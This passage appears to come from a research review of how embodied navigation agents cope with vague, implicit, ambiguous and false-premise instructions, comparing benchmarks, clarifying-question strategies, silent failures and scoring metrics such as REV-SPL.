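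In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the prompt reduced the relative drop in success from full to short instructions from 34.73% to 11.29%. Part of this improvement came from a lower starting point, because success on the full instructions fell 3.5 points, from 43.51% to 39.98%. The figures imply that success on the short instructions rose from 28.4% to about 35.5%, recovering about 7 of the 15 points lost without the prompt.

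This result helps separate redundant details from necessary ones. The prompt adds no information about the room or the task, so wherever it turned a failure into a success, either the short instruction was sufficient or the model guessed better. The prompt also lowered the score on full instructions, so it isn't a general improvement. At least some of the original decline therefore came from how the model handled short instructions. The remaining 8 points of the decline could come from the same weakness or from missing details that the agent needed.

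A prompt cannot supply a detail that only the speaker knows, such as which of three upstairs bedrooms they mean. Questions about photographs have the same problem. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), Choi, Son and colleagues collected 653 questions that people had posted in Korean online communities and rewrote each one to state what the asker had left out. The rewriting raised scores by 8 to 22 points across 39 models. Models did worse on the original questions with web search than on the rewritten ones without it, presumably because a search engine cannot find out what a particular person had in mind.

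### From a named object to a need

VagueBench isolates how much an agent depends on wording. The short instruction usually still names the object and the desired result, so an agent that understands the task should do as well with it as with the longer version. *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates an earlier step, inferring the goal. The agent is told "I need to rinse these ingredients" and has to work out that it should look for a sink.

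The benchmark contains 500 such needs, which refer to 64 kinds of object in 176 simulated indoor scenes. Each need is written in four styles, none of which names the object. The formal style is polished, the natural one sounds like everyday speech, the casual one has four to nine words, and the emotional one focuses on the speaker's feelings. All four share the same starting point and target, so a difference between their scores reflects the phrasing or variation between runs.

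Qian and colleagues also sorted the needs by the kind of clue that points to the object. In the table, the examples for events and physical states come from their paper, and the other two are invented. Success rates are averages over three models.

| Cue type | What the speaker mentions | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event script | An activity | "I need to rinse these ingredients." | 28.7% |
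| Inner state | A feeling, desire or bodily state | "I'm exhausted and want to lie down." | 25.1% |
| Physical state | A condition of the surroundings | "The room feels stuffy." | 19.2% |
| Affordance | What the object does or looks like | "I want something that shows my reflection." | 18.5% |

The three models, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, each ran the same navigation agent. The agent has a depth camera and access to its position, builds a map, and uses a separate program to detect objects. An episode ends when the agent has enough visual evidence that it is beside the target, or after 30 steps. It succeeds if the agent ends within 2 metres of the target, a stricter limit than the 3 metres in R2R. Each model attempted all 2,000 instructions, with these results in per cent.

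| | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right kind of object | 50.4 | 44.1 | 50.4 | 48.3 |
| Came within 2 m at any moment (OSR) | 69.1 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| Ended within 2 m (SR) | 24.9 | 24.1 | 25.7 | 24.9 |
| Ended within 1 m with the object in view | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Phrasing made little difference on average, with success ranging from 23.9% for the casual style to 26.7% for the formal one. Results for individual needs were much less stable. Only 5.6% to 9.6% of needs, depending on the model, led to success in all four styles. Qian and colleagues ran each wording once per model, so it is hard to tell how much of this instability comes from phrasing rather than chance.

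### Where the search for a suitable object fails

On average, 75% of episodes failed. In 44% of all episodes, the agent came within 2 metres of the target but ended up somewhere else, and in 31% it never came that close. Qian and colleagues conclude that finishing in the right place is the main bottleneck, ahead of understanding the need.

But the agents came close to the target more often than they named it. In at least 20% of episodes, they must have passed the right object without recognising it as what the speaker needed. Successful walks averaged 24 metres, and an agent that travels that far indoors will pass many objects by accident. An agent that has not worked out that it needs a sink has no reason to stop at one, so some apparent stopping failures are failures to infer the goal.

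The agents failed in different ways depending on the type of cue. With affordance cues, they came within 2 metres of the target in 81% of episodes but rarely ended there. With physical-state cues, they came that close in only 57%, perhaps because a stuffy room gives little indication of what to look for. Qian and colleagues do not separate the episodes in which the agent chose to stop from those in which it ran out of steps, so it is unclear how many of these failures were silent.

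To measure more directly how much inferring the goal hurt performance, Qian and colleagues replaced each need in the 500 formal instructions with the name of the target and ran the Gemini agent again.

| Gemini agent, formal style | Need only | Target named |
|---|---|---|
| Came within 2 m at any moment | 70.6% | 77.6% |
| Ended within 2 m | 28.0% | 44.8% |
| Ended within 1 m with the object in view | 6.6% | 12.4% |

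Naming the object raised success by 16.8 points but raised the rate of reaching the target's surroundings by only 7 points, so most of the benefit came from ending in the right place once the agent was nearby. This fits the suspicion that some stopping failures begin with a wrong idea of the goal. Even with the object named, the agent still failed in 55% of episodes, so failure to infer the goal explains less than a quarter of its original failures.

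### Whether people would find the same object

"I need something to warm this food" could refer to a microwave, an oven or a stove. If a kitchen has all three, an agent that stops at the oven makes a sensible choice but fails if the hidden target is the microwave. Qian and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. They checked half of the needs by hand and replaced 27 items in a final audit because the target was not unique or the picture was unsuitable.

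A language model also rated how clearly each need pointed to its target, but it was given the target's name and a photograph of the room. Knowing the answer makes it easier to agree that a request refers to the microwave. No people attempted the searches, so some of the failures may come from needs that fit more than one object.

*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people, though on written plans for robots rather than navigation. It pairs explicit instructions such as "Retrieve a drink" with implicit ones such as "I'm thirsty", using the same image and goal. People scored about as well on the implicit versions (61.1 out of 100) as on the explicit ones (59.9). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on explicit instructions, fell 18.5 points, from 79.9 to 61.4. It scored higher than people on explicit instructions, so human performance is not an upper limit on this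 test.

The image matters more when the goal is implicit. GPT-5.4 scored about 75 on explicit instructions with or without the image. On implicit ones, it scored 50.8 with the image and 38.5 without, so the image helped it infer what the person wanted, but its score was still about 24 points lower than on explicit instructions.

Asking a model to state the speaker's goal before it plans does not help if the model states the wrong goal. When Luo and colleagues tried this on 61 planning questions with three leading models, GPT-5's score rose 1.6 points, Claude Opus 4.7's did not change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 3.1 points.

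### Newer agents that search for what a person needs

Later agents do better at finding suitable objects. *SuperNav* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to choose where to go by marking a point in a camera image. Other software handles the movement. The paper tests this system on 200 needs with one to eight stages each. To prepare a workspace, for example, the agent has to find a table, notice a vase in the way and find a shelf for it.

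SuperNav succeeded in 59.5% of these tasks, compared with 25.5% for StreamVLN and 25.0% for Uni-NaVid. Its successor, *SuperNav-1.5* (2026), succeeded in 61.0% and took much more direct paths, raising SPL from 0.18 to 0.39. These rates are not comparable with the 24.9% on IntentionNav because the tasks, buildings and rules for success all differ.

SuperNav seems to be better at searching in general, so better inference of needs may not be the main reason for its lead. When Zhang and colleagues asked for one specific object, SuperNav succeeded in 78% of tasks and Uni-NaVid in 34%, which is wider than the gap for instructions that stated a need.

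The model can also report failure by labelling a request "blocked" rather than "achieved" at the end of a task, which exposes a failure that might otherwise have been silent. The "achieved" label is only the model's own assessment, so Zhang and colleagues measure success separately. They do not report how often the model labelled a request "achieved" after going to the wrong object.

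## Several objects fit the description

A person who says "find the chair" has named the object, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from a need. But a house may hold a dozen chairs, and the speaker usually has one in mind. Finding that particular chair is called instance navigation. In the easier task of object navigation, any chair counts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-LN Bench*, trained an agent to find objects by type. It succeeded in 59.3% of episodes on an object-navigation benchmark but only 14.8% on their own benchmark, which requires finding a particular object. The gap is very large, though the two benchmarks may differ in other ways.

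As with the three upstairs bedrooms, only the speaker can supply the missing detail, either by describing the object more fully at the start or by answering the agent's questions. Several teams have tested both options with simulated users, who know the target, reply at once and are meant to answer truthfully. A real person may be in another room, misremember the chair's colour or misunderstand the question, so the gains from dialogue in these tests are probably a best case.

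### Why agents accept the first match

VLFM, a common starting point for newer agents, was designed for object navigation. It maps the boundary between explored and unexplored space and walks towards the part that looks most likely to lead to the named object, while a detector checks the camera images for objects of that type. When the detector finds a chair, VLFM walks to it and stops. This is sensible if any chair will do, but if the instruction refers to one of six chairs in a house and all are equally easy to find, VLFM reaches the right one about one time in six and gives no sign when it stops at a wrong one.

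As with the first room with French doors, the agent has no reason to doubt that the first chair is the right one. People make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues had pairs of people do the task, with one navigating and the other answering questions. The pairs rarely failed, but some failures occurred when the navigator saw only one candidate in a room and stopped there without asking.

In *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency without navigation. A model receives a description and a series of images. The last image shows the target, and the earlier ones show other objects of the same type. For each image, the model can accept the object, reject it or ask a simulated user a question. The episode ends at the first wrong decision.

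When the description gave only a category, such as "bed", the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-30B made 2% of the decisions correctly. Since the first image always shows a wrong object, the model must have accepted the first object almost every time. Light-CoNav, a smaller model that Zorzi and colleagues trained for the task, scored 6%. When the description also included the object's colour, a distinctive feature and its surroundings, Qwen3-VL-30B's score rose to 54% and Light-CoNav's to 68%.

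A stronger model can avoid the mistake. Gemini 3 Flash made the correct decision 93% of the time across all levels of detail. It asked roughly one question per image, while Qwen3-VL-30B asked one for every eight or nine images. However, the test shows each candidate in a clear picture, whereas an agent in a building has to find the candidates first.

### CoIN: when to ask about an object

*Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoIN, a task in which the request can be as short as "Find the picture". The benchmark has 1,649 episodes in scanned homes. Each home contains at least two distractors (other objects of the same type as the target), and about five on average. The agent can take up to 500 actions and must stop within 0.25 metres of a suitable viewing position for the target. R2R's limit of 3 metres would be too loose here because two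 chairs are often closer together than that.

Taioli and colleagues added a module called AIUTA to VLFM. It takes over whenever the detector reports an object of the right type. A vision-language model describes the object, and a language model writes questions to check the details, such as whether the picture frame is black. The vision-language model must answer yes, no or "I don't know". Its probabilities for the three answers give an uncertainty score:

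$$u = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

The score is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one answer and 1 when all three answers are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.36, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.94. AIUTA discards details that score above 0.75 because the model may have hallucinated them.

The language model then rates how well the remaining description matches what the user has said about the target, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the rating is 7 or higher, the agent stops at the object. If it is below 5, the agent moves on without asking. Otherwise, it asks the user an open question, adds the answer to its list of facts and rates the object again, for up to four rounds.

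Suppose the agent is looking for a picture of a landscape. It rates a family portrait 1 and walks past. It rates a landscape in a black frame 6, so it asks the user about the frame. If the user says the frame is black, the rating rises to 9 and the agent stops.

But AIUTA rates each object separately, so if the house has two landscapes in black frames, the agent stops at whichever it finds first. *ProCompNav* (2026) addresses this by collecting a pool of candidates and then asking yes-or-no questions that distinguish between them.

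The table gives success rates for the whole CoIN benchmark, averaged over its three parts in proportion to their size.

| Agent | Information about the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VLFM | Category | 0.2% |
| Monolithic | Full description | 6.2% |
| PSL | Full description | 7.6% |
| OVON | Category | 8.3% |
| AIUTA | Category and answers | 8.7% |

AIUTA asked between 1.1 and 1.7 questions per successful episode, depending on the part of the benchmark, and did at least as well as agents that received a full description. Its advantage was clearest for types of object that the trained agents had not encountered, where it succeeded in 6.7% of episodes, compared with 4.6% for the best of the other agents.

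All these rates are very low, and confusion between similar objects explains only some of the failures. The published rates imply that VLFM stopped at the target in 3 episodes and at a distractor in about 52. In the other 97% of episodes, it did not stop close enough to any object of the right type.

Taioli and colleagues also had 20 volunteers answer AIUTA's questions in 40 episodes, all with targets that the detector could recognise. AIUTA succeeded in 42.5% of them and did equally well with the simulated user, though 40 episodes are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The volunteers had a picture of the target and were told to answer truthfully, which makes them more reliable than someone speaking from memory. The much higher success rate in these episodes suggests that many of AIUTA's failures in other episodes came from targets it could not detect.

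The simulated user could also give wrong answers, because it was a small vision-language model working from a picture of the target. Zorzi and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the original one, later criticised the quality of its answers and found invented details in the benchmark's written descriptions. They replaced both, but their best agent still succeeded in only 10 to 14% of episodes, depending on the part of the benchmark.

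### VL-LN Bench: a full description or a few questions

VL-LN Bench gives two instructions for each target. One names only the category, as in "Search for the chair". The other describes the object's appearance and surroundings in enough detail to distinguish it from every other object in the house. With both, researchers can measure how much performance drops without the description and how much of that loss an agent can recover by asking questions.

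An oracle helper, a program that has information about the target and the building's layout, answers three kinds of question. If the agent asks about the target's attributes, the helper describes them. If it asks for directions, the helper describes the next 4 metres of the shortest path. If it asks whether it is looking at the right object, the helper answers yes when the target is in the centre of the view and within 3 metres.

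Huang and colleagues trained an agent called VLLN-D on example dialogues and tested it in 500 episodes. The table gives its success rates.

| Instruction | Without answers | With answers |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 15.4% | 20.2% |
| Full description | 21.8% | 25.0% |

Without answers, the full description raised success by 6.4 points, to 21.8%. Answering an average of 1.76 questions instead raised it by 4.8 points, to 20.2%. Huang and colleagues conclude that dialogue guides the agent less well than a full description, but the difference is only eight episodes and could easily be chance.

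A single question raised success only from 15.4% to 15.8%. The agent usually asked about one attribute, such as colour, and could not follow up. With a limit of two questions, success reached 18.6%.

People do far better with about the same number of questions. In a sample of 100 episodes, pairs of people succeeded 93% of the time, and the navigator asked an average of 2.04 questions. VLLN-D succeeded in 16% of these episodes when a person answered its questions and in 17% when the oracle helper did, so the quality of the answers was not the main obstacle.

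### The limits of a better description

With the full description and the helper's answers, VLLN-D still failed in 375 of 500 episodes. Huang and colleagues sorted these failures as follows.

| What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right area but did not recognise the target | 150 | 40.0% |
| Stopped at another object of the same type | 124 | 33.1% |
| Stopped slightly too far from the target | 55 | 14.7% |
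| Ran out of steps without getting near the target | 46 | 12.3% |

In 274 failures, or 73%, the agent missed the target or mistook another object for it despite having a detailed description. This limits what fuller instructions can achieve. Giving the agent the full description and answers, instead of just the object's category, eliminated only 48 of 423 failures, or 11%.

Huang and colleagues blame the agent's difficulty in matching written attributes to what it sees. That probably doesn't explain all 274 cases, because an agent can pass close to a target behind a wall without ever seeing it. The sorting may also be imprecise. By these counts, the agent came near the target in 330 episodes, but its oracle success rate of 58.8% implies 294.

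An agent may also fail to process the image that contains the target, and a better description cannot help with that. In *GG-Nav*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 373 failures of another trained agent on VL-LN Bench. The target had appeared in the camera images in 254 of them. In 153, it was visible only briefly, in images that the model never received because the system passes on only a sample of the images to save time.

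Zhu and colleagues therefore built an agent that checks all the images between decisions and marks every object of the requested type. They report a success rate 16.6% above the previous best on VL-LN Bench, so part of the problem can be solved without changing the instructions.

In another 75 of the 373 failures, the agent had detected the target, sometimes confirming it with the helper, but did not stop close enough. In an example from a related benchmark in *Ask to Evolve* (2026), an agent identified the right bookcase, the one with diamond-shaped compartments, by asking questions, but stopped 0.73 metres from the reference position, outside the 0.25-metre limit. A person who wanted to know which bookcase it was might have been satisfied.

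### SAIN's failure table

In *SAIN*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a different agent on VL-LN Bench with category-only instructions. The agent combines existing models and needs no navigation training. It stores every answer it receives. Descriptions become facts about the target, directions become a preferred corridor on its map, and a yes or no marks an object as confirmed or rejected. Like AIUTA, SAIN rates each candidate against the facts it has collected.

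Without dialogue, SAIN succeeded in 11.6% of episodes. One question about what the target looks like raised this to 20.6%, and unlimited further questions raised it to 25.4%, with an average of 4.58 questions per episode. SAIN's first question helped far more than VLLN-D's, perhaps because the answer can contain more than one detail. In a published example, the helper describes a washing machine's colour, shape and type, and says it is in the storage room.

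The table shows how the episodes ended. The names in quotation marks are Cao and colleagues' categories, and the success counts are calculated from the success rates.

| Outcome | No dialogue | One question | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 58 | 103 | 127 |
| Came within 3 m of the target at some point but did not finish successfully ("wrong detection") | 212 | 98 | 93 |
| Stopped without ever coming within 3 m ("ambiguity") | 106 | 198 | 191 |
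| Never came within 3 m and never stopped ("exploration fail") | 114 | 81 | 79 |
| Stopped between 0.25 and 1 m from the target ("stop fail") | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| All failures | 442 | 397 | 373 |

Successes and failures add up to 500 in every column. Successes, wrong detections and stop failures also add up to the number of episodes in which SAIN came within 3 metres of the target, as calculated from its oracle success rate. The definitions therefore fit the other results.

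The category names can be misleading, though. "Wrong detection" covers any failed episode in which SAIN came near the target but didn't stop within a metre of it, including episodes in which it walked past the target. "Ambiguity" covers every stop by an agent that never came near the target, whatever object it stopped at, whereas in VL-LN Bench it means that the agent stopped at an object of the right type.

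Cao and colleagues take the fall in wrong detections from 212 to 93 as evidence that dialogue helps SAIN choose the right object. Success rose by 69 episodes, but SAIN also came within 3 metres of the target in 50 fewer episodes, 230 instead of 280. The drop of 119 wrong detections therefore reflects both better choices and more episodes in which SAIN never got near the target.

Questions about the route helped more than questions about whether an object was the right one. Asking up to three route questions after the initial description raised success from 20.6% to 22.6%, while asking up to three confirmation questions lowered it to 17.4%, although both changes could be due to chance. A confirmation only helps if the agent has already found the right object. The helper also says yes whenever the target is in view and within 3 metres, even if the agent is asking about a similar chair next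 to it, so the agent may accept the wrong chair.

### Whether dialogue made failures harder to notice

All of SAIN's "ambiguity" failures are silent, because the agent stopped far from the target as if it had arrived. The few stop failures are silent too. The "exploration fail" cases are visible, because the agent never stopped. With dialogue, the failures known to be silent rose from 116 to 201, and those known to be visible fell from 114 to 79.

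The wrong detections may include both silent failures, in which the agent walked past the target and stopped at another object, and runs in which it kept walking until it ran out of steps. Cao and colleagues do not separate the two. If fewer than 85 of the 212 wrong detections without dialogue ended in a stop, dialogue increased the number of silent failures, regardless of how the 93 wrong detections with dialogue ended. If the same share of wrong detections ended in a stop in both conditions, silent failures increased as long as that share was below 71%.

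Dialogue probably increased the number of silent failures by turning some visible failures into silent ones, although the table compares totals and does not track individual episodes. Episodes lasted 468 steps on average without dialogue, 248 with one question and 218 with unlimited questions. If the limit was 500 steps, as in CoIN, most episodes without dialogue ended close to it. Many of the 212 agents probably passed the target and were still searching when time ran out.

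The similarity rating is a plausible explanation. An agent that knows only the word "chair" has little to compare a candidate with. Once it has a description, it can stop at the first chair that seems to match. When Cao and colleagues replaced the rating process with a single direct question to a vision-language model, walks became almost twice as long and SAIN came near the target in 70% of episodes instead of 46%. Its success rate barely changed, at 24.0%. The rating process thus ends many walks early, often before the agent gets near the target.

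A stop after dialogue is probably still more likely to be correct than one without it. If all the wrong detections ended in a stop, 15% of stops were correct without dialogue and 30% with it. If none did, 33% were correct without dialogue and 39% with it. But the agent stops more often when it can ask questions, and most of its stops are still wrong. Someone who has just answered four or five questions may well assume that the agent has understood.

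Dialogue does not have to increase silent failures. Huang and colleagues compared VLLN-D with a similar agent that could not ask questions, giving both instructions that named only the target's category. VLLN-D stopped at the wrong object of the right type 145 times, compared with 159 for the other agent. It ran out of steps before getting near the target 71 times, compared with 89.

### Counting the cost of questions

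An agent can also raise its success rate by asking for the next stretch of the route again and again. The helper then leads it to the target, and the agent hardly has to distinguish one chair from another. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, argue that a plain success rate hides this. They multiply each success by

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\right)$$

where n is the number of questions and w is the price of each. A route question costs 0.240, a question about appearance 0.182, one about the room 0.162 and a confirmation 0.103. A success after one appearance question and one confirmation counts as 0.75. With one appearance question and three route questions, it counts as 0.41.

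Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate how much each kind of detail reduces uncertainty in existing navigation instructions and dialogues, then used the ratings to set the penalty for each kind of question. The penalties therefore reflect how much help the agent received, not how much each question bothers the user. A user might prefer being asked once for directions to being asked four times whether an object is the right one.

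### Ask-to-Act: learning to ask useful questions

AIUTA asks according to fixed thresholds, and VLLN-D learned from scripted dialogues. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang et al., 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and learns from a numerical reward. In its task, Ask-to-Act, a simulated robot receives a request such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. The robot has to find the cups, work out which one the user wants and deliver it. It chooses from 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the sofa, so it does not have to steer.

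It can ask only whether the object has a certain appearance, location or size, and the simulated user answers yes or no. For each task, a language model with complete information about the scene worked out in advance which sequences of questions would identify the object. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = 10\,S_t + 2.5\,G_t + \frac{1}{K}\,U_t - 0.05\,B_t - 0.01$$

S is 1 when the robot completes the task, G is 1 when it achieves an intermediate goal such as picking up the right cup, U is 1 when it asks a useful question, and B is 1 when a question exceeds the budget. Each is 0 otherwise. K is the smallest number of questions that can resolve the ambiguity, and it is also the default budget. If a task needs three questions, each useful one is worth a third of a point, up to a total of one point.

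An unnecessary question carries a small penalty by comparison. The agent loses 0.05 points for exceeding the budget and 0.01 for the extra step. The delay also lowers the value of the final reward by roughly 0.1 points, because training discounts rewards by 1% per step. Since success is worth 10 points, an extra question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points.

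Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a small model with 0.5 billion parameters this way and compared it with GPT-4o and with the same small model trained on about 40,000 example episodes. The table gives success rates in homes that were not used to train the small models. The harder tasks need more questions, for example because there are three or four similar objects instead of two. The last column gives the ratio of questions asked to the minimum needed, first for familiar kinds of task and then for harder ones.

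| Agent | Familiar tasks | Harder tasks | Questions asked ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of object, perfect execution | 37.3% | 23.7% | – |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| Small model trained on examples | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| GPT-4o with text about what it has explored, and examples | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| Small model with reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |
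| GPT-4o with a complete text description of the home, and examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 / 1.9 |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning did best among those that had to explore the home. GPT-4o did even better when given a complete and accurate list of everything in the home. It could work out what to ask once it knew all the candidates, so much of the difficulty lies in finding them.

However, the trained agent asked about two and a half times as many questions as necessary, which fits the small penalty for an extra question. Ramrakhya and colleagues also report an efficiency score that divides each success by one plus the number of missing or unnecessary questions. On the harder tasks, the trained agent scored 32.4%, practically the same as GPT-4o when given text about what it had explored (32.2%). Agents trained with larger question budgets succeeded more often but also asked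 more questions.

The reward for useful questions was essential. An agent rewarded only for completing the task never succeeded. Another agent, also rewarded for reaching intermediate goals, asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary on familiar tasks but completed only 34.9% of them. It did about as well as an agent that could not ask questions (33.7%) and slightly worse than choosing at random. Its questions did not help it find out which object the user wanted.

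Ask-to-Act permits only three kinds of question, which made it practical to prepare truthful answers in advance but makes the conversation less efficient than an ordinary one. A person who hears "Is it the red cup?" might reply, "No, the green one by the sink." In Ask-to-Act, the user says only "no", and the robot has to ask about the next cup.

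## The named object is not there

In the searches for a particular chair or picture, the target was always somewhere in the building. When the named object is absent, an agent that can only stop at an object cannot respond correctly, and asking which one the speaker means does not help. The correct response is to search the place named in the instruction and report that the object is not there.

People give such instructions by mistake. *VLN-NF* cites a memory experiment by Hongbin Wang and colleagues (2002), in which people gave the wrong location for an item in about one attempt in seven. So someone may well send a robot to the kitchen for a plate that is in the lounge.

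### Instructions without a target

*VLN-NF* turned REVERIE instructions into false-premise instructions. GPT-3.5 received each instruction, the name of its target and a list of the objects in the target room. It had to replace the target with a plausible object that was not on the list and adjust the verb to fit. An instruction to turn off the exhaust fan in the laundry room became one to go there and "sit on the stool".

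A vision model then looked for a stool in every panorama of the laundry room. If it detected one in any view, GPT-3.5 had to choose another object. People checked a random 5% of the results, about 165 rooms, and found the supposedly absent object in fewer than 2% of them.

The unseen split has 718 pairs of instructions in ten buildings. Each pair contains an original instruction and a false version with the same starting point and target room. Half of the instructions are correct, so an agent that always reports a missing object is wrong half the time. An object counts as missing if it is not in the named room, so an instruction that places a stool in the laundry room is still false if the only stool is in the garage.

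### Giving up before the search is complete

An obvious remedy is to give the agent a NOT-FOUND action. The researchers added one to DUET, the map-building agent that Abraham and colleagues tested on R2R-ULN, and trained it to copy example searches. DUET learned to reach the right room fairly often, but tended to give up before searching it properly.

There are many sensible ways to search a room, and each example shows only one. The camera image also doesn't show that the search is complete, because the last view of a thoroughly searched kitchen looks like any other view of a kitchen. To know when to give up, the agent has to keep track of what it has already seen, and copying the final NOT-FOUND does not teach it to do that. Guessing also scores fairly well in training, since half of the training instructions are false.

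Agents have similar trouble learning to stop at objects that do exist. In *StopWatch* (2026), an agent searching for new kinds of object came within 0.25 metres of one in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. The agent learns by copying example walks, and each walk has many steps that teach it to search but only one STOP. Success rose to 89% when the agent was told before each action whether the goal was in view and how far away it was. An agent looking for an absent object never sees its goal, so it has even less evidence for deciding when to stop.

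### Scoring the search as well as the answer

If the score depended only on the final answer, an agent could earn credit by entering the laundry room and immediately guessing NOT-FOUND. The researchers therefore devised Reach-Explore-Verify SPL (REV-SPL), which also takes the search into account. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{REV-SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\, D_i\, C_i\, \frac{\min(p_i,\ell_i)}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

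R is 1 if the agent enters the right room, and D is 1 if it correctly decides between FOUND and NOT-FOUND. Each is 0 otherwise. C is coverage, the share of the room's labelled objects that the agent has had in view. The agent's search inside the room has length p, and a reference search has length ℓ. The fraction at the end, the length factor, is the shorter of these lengths divided by the longer.

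If the instruction gives a nearby landmark, such as "beside the chair", the reference search path visits the camera points from which the original target was visible. Otherwise, it keeps moving to the neighbouring point that reveals the most new objects.

Suppose the reference search is 8 metres long, and two agents enter the laundry room and correctly report that there is no stool. The first sees half of the objects and walks 4 metres, so it scores 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.25. The second sees all of them but walks 16 metres, so it scores 1 × 8/16 = 0.5. The first agent scores lower because searching only half the room reduces both its coverage and its length factor.

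The agent thus loses credit if its search is shorter or longer than the reference. The formula also applies to correct instructions, so an agent that spots the exhaust fan after walking 1 metre and stops there, as a person would, can score at most 1/8 if the reference search is 8 metres long.

### What keeps the scores low

The table shows the results in unseen buildings. NavGPT gives a language model written descriptions of the camera images, and MapGPT adds a map in words. The Gemini agent sees the images directly, with numbered markers on the places it can go. ROAM is the researchers' own agent. All figures except the search length are percentages.

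| Agent | Reaches the room | Reaches it and decides correctly | Coverage | Search length | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 59.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 80.9 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 22.0 | 5.6 |

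ROAM's REV-SPL is only 6.1%, but with GPT-3.5 it reaches the right room and decides correctly in 37.6% of episodes. Multiplying 37.6% by its coverage of 82.1% gives about 31%, so the length factor must reduce the score by a further four fifths. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages over different episodes, but it indicates that path length lowers ROAM's score the most, as it does DUET's. NavGPT scores low mainly because it seldom finds the room.

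The GPT-4o version of ROAM is better at reaching the room, covering it and deciding whether the object is there, but its REV-SPL is lower because it searches for more than twice as long. A user who wants to know whether the plate is in the kitchen might still prefer it.

The decisions are a more serious weakness. Once ROAM reaches the room, it decides correctly 64% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 66% with GPT-4o. DUET manages 63% and MapGPT 47%. Guessing would give about 50%, since half of the instructions are false. The researchers do not report how many of the wrong decisions were claims to have found an absent object, so the number of silent failures is unknown. The language models in these agents are old, and newer ones may decide better.

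### How ROAM divides the work

ROAM (Room-Object Aware Movement) uses one program to find the room and another to search it. The first is a version of DUET trained only on the part of each route leading to the room's entrance. The second, adapted from NavGPT, uses a language model to choose where to look next, based on image descriptions, detected objects and a record of places visited.

Language models are often poor at judging space, so another program estimates how far the agent could walk in each direction. It finds the floor in the camera image and follows it in steps of 10 centimetres until it meets an obstacle or a door frame. The prompt includes advice to prefer a direction with 5 metres of free floor over one with 1 metre, because more of the room may be unsearched there.

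Most of the gain comes from the program that finds the room. Adding it raised the share of episodes in which the language model reached the right room from 7.8% to 59.4%, and REV-SPL from 0.8% to 5.6%. The floor measurements then raised coverage from 79.2% to 82.1% and REV-SPL to 6.1%, but they hardly changed the share of episodes with the right room and the right decision.

ROAM answers FOUND as soon as an object detector is confident enough in any single view. It is supposed to answer NOT-FOUND only after it has run out of places to look or used up its search budget. This rule makes ROAM less likely to give up early, but it also means that one false detection can end the search with a wrong answer. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), an agent failed 178 of 600 searches for objects, and in 72 of those failures it stopped at something it had mistaken for the target. When the target is absent,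 every detection is false, and each new view adds another chance of one.

ROAM also reports objects missing when they are there. In 55.7% of these cases, it never reached the right room. The search program starts only inside that room, so these walks presumably ran out of steps and were counted as NOT-FOUND by default. Someone who hears "not found" could conclude that the fan is not in the laundry room, even though the robot never went there. Uncertain object recognition accounted for another 31.0% of the cases, and poor control of the search for 13.3%.

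### Questions that the agent should decline

A question can also have a false premise, as "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" does when there is no teddy bear. In embodied question answering, an agent answers questions about a building, either from a video of an earlier walk through it or by exploring it. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents abstain, or decline to answer, when they lack the necessary information.

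Unanswerable questions are common. The researchers had 50 people write 500 questions about indoor videos, and annotators judged 32.4% of them unanswerable. The researchers then built AbstainEQA, a benchmark with 1,636 unanswerable questions in five categories and as many answerable ones. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which human participants and two of the six tested models abstained. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the models.

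| Category | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False presupposition | The material of an absent teddy bear | 39.7 | 13.2 | 94.2 |
| Referential underspecification | What is on the white cabinet, when there are several | 4.4 | 3.7 | 88.6 |
| Information unavailability | Who put the vase on the table | 86.3 | 51.9 | 99.1 |
| Actionability limitation | What is inside a closed box | 60.9 | 25.1 | 98.7 |
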